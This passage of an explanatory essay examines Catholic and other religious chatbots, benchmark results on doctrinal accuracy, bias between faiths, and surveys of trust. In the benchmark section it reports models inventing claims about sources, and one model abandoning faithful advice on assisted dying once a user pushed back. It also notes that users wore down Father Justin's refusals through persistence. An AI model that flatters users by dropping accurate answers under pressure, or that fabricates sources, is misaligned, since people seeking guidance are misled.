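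*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tested 14 models on 120 scenarios about Christian doctrine and pastoral care. The models averaged 87 points out of 100 without special instructions and 91 with instructions on handling such questions. The largest gain, from 86 to 97, was in recognising when someone needed a pastor, a doctor, a lawyer or the emergency services. Father Justin lacked a similar skill, sending a penitent to a real priest. Even with instructions, the models still invented claims about sources, especially when asked to compare different Christian views. Graders found 54 invented claims among 2,198 answers of that kind. Chao treats the scores as upper bounds because a panel of simulated reviewers from five Christian traditions marked the answers about nine points lower.

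*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen et al., 2026) measured whether advice upheld the user's own religion, using 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, 76 of them Catholic. Advice scored −1 if it went against the tradition and +1 if a wise companion within the tradition would endorse it. The simulated user pushed back once after the first answer. On the Catholic and Sunni Muslim dilemmas, five models averaged −0.03 when they knew nothing of the user's faith, +0.40 when one line identified the user as a practising believer, and +0.71 when they had a one-page guide to the tradition. With the guide, the two best models averaged +0.96 on the Catholic dilemmas. A purpose-built Catholic chatbot can give its model that kind of guidance in every conversation.

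Some models still changed their answers when users pushed back. In one test, a Catholic had to decide whether a dying father should receive medical assistance in dying. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told that the user was a practising Catholic, first explained why the Church rejects this and what palliative care could offer, and scored +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and give the sensible answer. It agreed, said that the father's own choice would carry great weight, and scored −1. Users had got past Father Justin's refusals with similar persistence. With the guide, the scores of three of the five models barely fell under pressure. However, the guide was placed right next to the question, and Kadous and colleagues note that guidance has less effect when other text comes in between.

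The results for Islamic law are worse. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models without letting them look anything up. The best answered correctly 68 per cent of the time and hallucinated 21 per cent of the time. Six of the nine accepted false premises in more than 40 per cent of the questions designed to test this. The Gatorade question contained a similar trap. The models also did badly where they needed exact wording, such as the conditions of a contract. The Church's rules on valid sacraments are similarly exact. Another evaluation, *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), found missing or incomplete citations more often than entirely invented ones.

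Herzfeld's narrower prediction, that testing would never eliminate hallucinations, has been correct so far. But a well-instructed model in 2026 explains Christian doctrine reliably enough that occasional errors are no longer a good reason to reject the whole idea. This does not affect the arguments from ordination, embodiment and prudence, which did not rely on the errors.

### Whether AI treats religions alike

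People also take religious questions to general assistants, which have no declared faith. Researchers at the religious universities Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva have studied how these assistants behave (Religion News Service, 2026). *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty et al., 2026) tested 27 models on everyday questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), Americans expected religion to come up in 45 to 59 per cent of answers, depending on the topic, while models mentioned it in 5 to 16 per cent. The researchers chose the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch from a pool of 343, so the gap is probably smaller for such questions in general.

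For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, then asked for each model's thoughts. The prompts covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious and non-religious identities, so the researchers could compare, for example, a Catholic drawn to Buddhism with a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism. Another model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28 replies. For each religion, the researchers subtracted the average score for leaving from the average score for joining.

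On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism most, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58 per cent higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67 per cent lower. The models differed widely, however, and some favoured Buddhism while others disfavoured it.

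Israelsen and colleagues do not call this bias, because religions differ in what they require of members and how readily they accept converts, and a model may be responding to those differences. They also tested single questions with no earlier conversation, which is not how most people discuss leaving a religion, but the pattern persisted when they changed the wording. Users of a Catholic apologetics chatbot know that it will favour Catholicism, as it should, but people who ask a general assistant about converting have no such warning.

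## How religious chatbots gain or disclaim authority

The Father Justin chatbot drew its authority from a priest's title and collar, which most other religious chatbots lack. A chatbot can also gain authority by using a sacred name, answering confidently, citing official documents or getting a church's approval. Users can check a cited document and hold a church responsible for a chatbot it has approved, but a collar or a name only makes the answers feel more trustworthy.

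Most makers also try to limit the authority their product gains, as the table shows for six systems.

| System | What lends it authority | How its makers limit that authority |
|---|---|---|
| Father Justin (Catholic Answers) | A priest's title, collar and life story | Disclaimers around the app |
| Magisterium AI (Longbeard, a private company) | Its name and links to church documents | No character; warnings to check the answers |
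| Acutis AI (two American students) | A saint's name and a Catholic library | Reminders that it is software |
| Tumanko (a Serbian Orthodox monastery) | A robed, priest-like figure and the monastery's name | Information about the church and its history only |
| LOGOS (a Greek Orthodox diocese) | Its name and the diocese's endorsement | A stated role as an assistant, not a spiritual guide |
| "AI Jesus" (a Catholic chapel in Lucerne) | Christ's name and face, in a confessional | A two-month art experiment with staff nearby |

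### How Magisterium AI answers a question

The Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders launched Magisterium AI in 2023 through his company Longbeard, according to a critical column by Zagano (2025). It looks much like ChatGPT, with a text box for questions and no priest character. "Magisterium" is the Catholic term for the Church's teaching authority.

Magisterium AI's app store listing describes a "vector database" of church documents. Such a database stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts a user's question into numbers too and looks for the closest passages, so a question about walking out on a husband can find a text on the separation of spouses. A language model then normally writes the answer from those passages, and Magisterium AI adds links to the documents. At a forum in Rome in April 2024, Sanders asked it what the Church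 says about Islam. Catholic News Service reported that its answer began with the Church's esteem for Muslims and cited six documents.

At that time the library held more than 5,700 documents of church teaching and over 2,300 works of Catholic theology and philosophy. By July 2025 it had 27,000 documents and, by the company's count, up to 100,000 monthly users, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025). The later total may include the theological works, in which case the library had a little more than tripled. The figure in the store listing is now over 28,000.

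Father Michael Baggot, who spoke at the same forum, told the *National Catholic Register* that Magisterium AI's restricted database made it much less likely to mislead people than a general chatbot. That is plausible, but the database restricts only the passages the software looks up, and the model can still draw on the rest of its training, as Father Justin could.

In November 2026, Sanders restated his case for the project in Shiner (2026), *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*. He said Catholics have a duty to use the tools of their day, as the saints did, and compared AI to the printing press. Banning such tools, he said, would only drive people to private AI accounts that nobody in the Church can see or influence. He told the magazine America much the same, calling the technology "absolutely worth the risk" in Clarke (2026), *The Catholic tech leader facing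 the brave new A.I. world*. Sanders has a company to promote, and Longbeard has long sponsored Crux, which published Shiner's interview. His point about bans is still a good one, since people were already asking ChatGPT religious questions before Magisterium AI existed. But it supports having some kind of Catholic chatbot and gives users no way to judge how far to trust this one.

### Whether citations settle the question of authority

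Links to sources would have helped users catch some of Father Justin's mistakes. A parent who doubted the answer about baptism with Gatorade could have opened the canon and seen that it specifies water. But users who never open the links still rely on the chatbot's summary, just as Father Justin's users relied on its answers.

Someone also has to decide which documents go into the library and which should prevail when they conflict, and for Magisterium AI that is Longbeard. In 2024 Catholic News Service reported that the chatbot had answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, although the Vatican had recently allowed priests to judge when such a blessing was appropriate. The Vatican's doctrinal office had ruled against blessing same-sex unions in 2021. The software may have found that older ruling or given it too much weight, and a link to it would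 have made the outdated answer look well supported. Sanders replied that the tool was still in testing and that people should talk to a human being if an answer seemed imperfect, but that advice does little to help someone who can't tell that the answer is out of date.

Citations move much of the authority from the speaker to whoever selects and ranks the documents, although they let a careful reader check the answer. Sanders made a similar point about other companies' systems when he told Shiner that the Church shouldn't depend on systems it doesn't control, because "whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say". The same is true of Longbeard, which is a private company and not a church body. Sanders also proposed that the Vatican help create a benchmark for how faithfully AI models present Catholic teaching, which would let someone other than the seller judge the product.

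Marc Barnes, a Catholic writer, thinks better selection of content would not be enough. In New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, he accepted that the content "may be top-notch" but objected to a machine delivering it. He sees teaching the faith as a form of witness, in which a person vouches for what he says. He wrote that "no one is answering at all" when a chatbot replies that God is love, even though the words are true.

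Sanders answered that people consult Magisterium AI as they would a library's card catalogue, without seeking communion with it. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* quotes him as saying, "The AI is not the Magisterium". He argued that the name describes the program's contents, and compared it to a law library, which is not a judge. He prefers to think of the program as a librarian and resists making it sound like a priest.

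The comparison with a library works for the linked documents, because each encyclical or decree has the authority of a pope or council, but it works less well for the summary, which has no author. The product is also more personal than a card catalogue. When Barnes tried it, its replies included a good-morning greeting, a recommended prayer and the hope that he would "find peace in responding to His loving call". Longbeard tells users never to take an AI's word on faith alone, but its store listing advertises a "trustworthy source" and a "faithful response". A user who sees the advertisement first may not give the warning much weight.

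The two men also disagreed about papal approval. Sanders had described a message from Pope Leo XIV to a forum Sanders founded as "marching orders" for tools like Magisterium AI. Barnes objected that the pope had asked developers for moral discernment and had said that technological innovation can share in God's work of creation, but that this doesn't mean the Church needs chatbots. Barnes's argument is stronger. According to Catholic Stand, the Vatican has not formally approved Magisterium AI.

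### Saints' names, robes and official endorsement

Acutis AI, which appeared in 2026, is named after St Carlo Acutis, an Italian teenager who used the internet to spread the faith and died in 2006. Two brothers, Peter and Thomas Cooney, built it outside their university coursework, according to the University of Dallas' *Faith and Algorithms* (2026). They gave it a library of Catholic sources, including the Catechism and the writings of St Thomas Aquinas, but also wanted it to do the same everyday tasks as ChatGPT. By July it had about 5,000 users.

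Acutis AI is named after a saint but isn't meant to impersonate him. "We don't want it pretending to be a person," Peter Cooney said in Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future, brothers behind Acutis AI urge Catholics*. He said the brothers had designed the program to remind users that they are talking to a machine, which he thought especially important for children. The saint's name may still lead some Catholics to trust the program more, but the name doesn't suggest that it can do anything only a priest can do.

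Tumanko is closer to Father Justin, since the Tuman monastery in eastern Serbia presents it as a priest-like figure in a black robe, holding a smartphone. It had more than 800,000 interactions in its first 24 hours, and its servers crashed. Bogdanovski reports in *AI Jesus?* that it only provides information about the church and its history. That limit should make trouble over sacraments less likely, though Father Justin's makers also meant their chatbot only to answer questions. Unlike Father Justin and Magisterium AI, LOGOS, in Athens, has the full endorsement of a major church institution, the Metropolis of Nea Ionia. The chatbot's name is a title of Christ in St John's Gospel, but its chief creator calls it only "a careful theological assistant".

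### The "AI Jesus" in Lucerne

In late August 2024, about four months after Father Justin lost his title, Peter's Chapel, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, installed a chatbot with a much bolder persona, Jesus, in its confessional. Visitors saw a moving image of Jesus on a screen behind the lattice, and a voice answered their questions. The instructions for the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, began, "You are Jesus Christ, the son of God", and the software supplied it with Bible verses related to what each visitor had said. Conversations ended with a prayer or a blessing, according to *Deus in Machina*, by Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues.

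The character claimed to be a far higher figure than a priest, but its makers presented it as a temporary art installation. They chose Jesus for "maximum impact", hoping to make people think about AI and religion, whereas Catholic Answers chose a priest so that people would take the answers seriously. The claim to be Jesus was also harder to believe, because people talk to real priests by video but don't expect to find Christ on a 32-inch screen.

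Most of the safeguards were outside the model. Signs and staff told visitors that this was not a confession and asked them not to identify themselves. A filter removed identifying words from what visitors said, and a theologian was often present to talk with them afterwards. In the final version, visitors heard a notice about data and had to press a button to continue.

The team exercised much less control over what the avatar might say. Philipp Haslbauer, who ran the technical side, said they used no specific safeguards because GPT-4o handled controversial topics fairly well, according to ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*. The basic instructions that Haslbauer and colleagues published require the model to follow people's requests and contain no rule against giving absolution. The researchers do not report that the avatar gave any, but they had not fully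 analysed the transcripts when they wrote. The disclaimer also did not reach everyone. The Independent's *‘AI Jesus’ takes confessions at Swiss church* reported that parishioners could confess their sins to the avatar.

The avatar held about 900 conversations in two months, some of them with returning visitors, and nearly 300 people filled in questionnaires. ABC News, citing the project's findings, reported that most visitors were Christians aged 40 to 70, that many came out moved or deep in thought, and that more Catholics than Protestants found the experience stimulating. Marco Schmid, the chapel's theologian, was struck by how seriously people talked to the avatar. Others found the answers shallow, and some people online called the project blasphemous. The favourable reactions came from people who had chosen to enter the booth and, often, to fill in a questionnaire afterwards.

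Haslbauer and colleagues had also run a pilot study, in which 18 people gave generally favourable ratings. The pilot used an earlier version with a voice but no face, in an ordinary room, so its ratings don't measure what the avatar or the confessional added. One participant thought a persona as important as Jesus was wrong for regular use.

### What Pope Leo and the Vatican have said

In an interview with the journalist Elise Allen on 30 July 2025, published that September, Pope Leo XIV said someone had asked his permission to create an artificial pope that would give personal audiences on a website and answer people's questions. "I'm not going to authorize that," he said. He said the pope was "high on the list" of people an avatar should not represent, and he warned that such things create "a fake world" in which people wonder what is true. According to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes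 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025), he also said that people discover God's presence in human relationships.

Leo's worry about a fake world could also apply to an invented priest. But he was refusing the use of his own identity, and Father Justin did not represent any living priest. Leo's refusal is evidence of what he thinks about such characters, but it is not a ban on all of them.

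Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May 2026. As a formal letter of papal teaching, it carries more weight than an interview. Catholic Standard reported that it discusses AI's opportunities and dangers and urges developers to make the technology serve the dignity of the human person and never replace it. A critic of clergy personas could reasonably appeal to that principle, but it is general, and Peter Cooney took the same letter as support for building Acutis AI.

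The Vatican also has internal guidelines, in force since January 2025, that require the disclosure of AI-generated content and prohibit AI that conflicts with the Church's mission, according to Fortune (2026). They don't single out priest characters and would not ordinarily govern a lay organisation in the United States. A more specific rule may come from the AI commission that Leo approved in May 2026, which brings together seven Vatican bodies to draft policy.

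### What surveys show about trust

The most widely quoted figures come from Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026). Barna, a company that researches religion in America, surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025, using quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, region, education and income. Thirty per cent of all adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is "just as trustworthy" as a pastor's, as did 34 per cent of practising Christians, 39 per cent of Generation Z and 44 per cent of millennials. Christianity Daily gives the millennial figure as 40 per cent and explains that "agree" includes people who agreed only somewhat.

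A high score on this question doesn't necessarily mean much trust in AI, because someone who trusts neither chatbots nor pastors can agree that they are equally trustworthy. The figures for age groups are also imprecise. If Generation Z made up a fifth of the sample, which is a guess, chance alone could move its result by five or six points either way.

In one survey, 48 per cent of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but 72 per cent were concerned about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. In a separate survey of 442 Protestant pastors, only 12 per cent said they would trust AI with spiritual growth.

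Readers of the magazine U.S. Catholic were more reserved. In a survey published with *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?* (Hunter, 2026), 38 per cent had asked a chatbot about faith or spirituality. Only 16 per cent would feel comfortable telling one something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor, while 72 per cent disagreed, most of them strongly. The 16 per cent is a very rough figure for the shy people Moore, Sargeant and Herzfeld disagreed about. The magazine invites readers to answer each survey after an essay arguing one side of the issue, so the respondents chose themselves and may well have just read that essay. Their answers can't be generalised to all Catholics.

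In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) asked 18 university chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to build four chatbots each with a tool for customising ChatGPT. One was for students in general, and the others were for three invented students, one dealing with a change of identity, one with grief and one with questions of faith. The chaplains tested their chatbots and discussed them in interviews.

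A few chaplains were cautiously optimistic, but most complained that the chatbots gave long answers too quickly, asked too many questions, and gave no sense that anyone was listening. They also said that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a student the way a chaplain does, which is close to Barnes's objection that nobody is accountable for the answer. Chaplains have an obvious interest in believing their work is hard to replace, and no real students used the chatbots. But the chaplains had written the chatbots' instructions themselves, so they could not simply blame a developer who knew nothing about pastoral care.

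None of this evidence shows whether a clergy persona makes people more likely to believe a chatbot. Barna asked about advice from AI in general, the magazine's readers answered about chatbots in general, and the chaplains judged chatbots they had made themselves. To measure the persona's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the same answers from a priest figure, a lay figure or a plain text box, and then compare how far they believed them. Some of the answers should be wrong, to test whether people are less likely to notice errors when they come from a priest figure. The Lucerne team did not compare personas either, though Haslbauer and colleagues suggest that future work could remove Jesus from the installation and test whether visitors still feel a spiritual connection.
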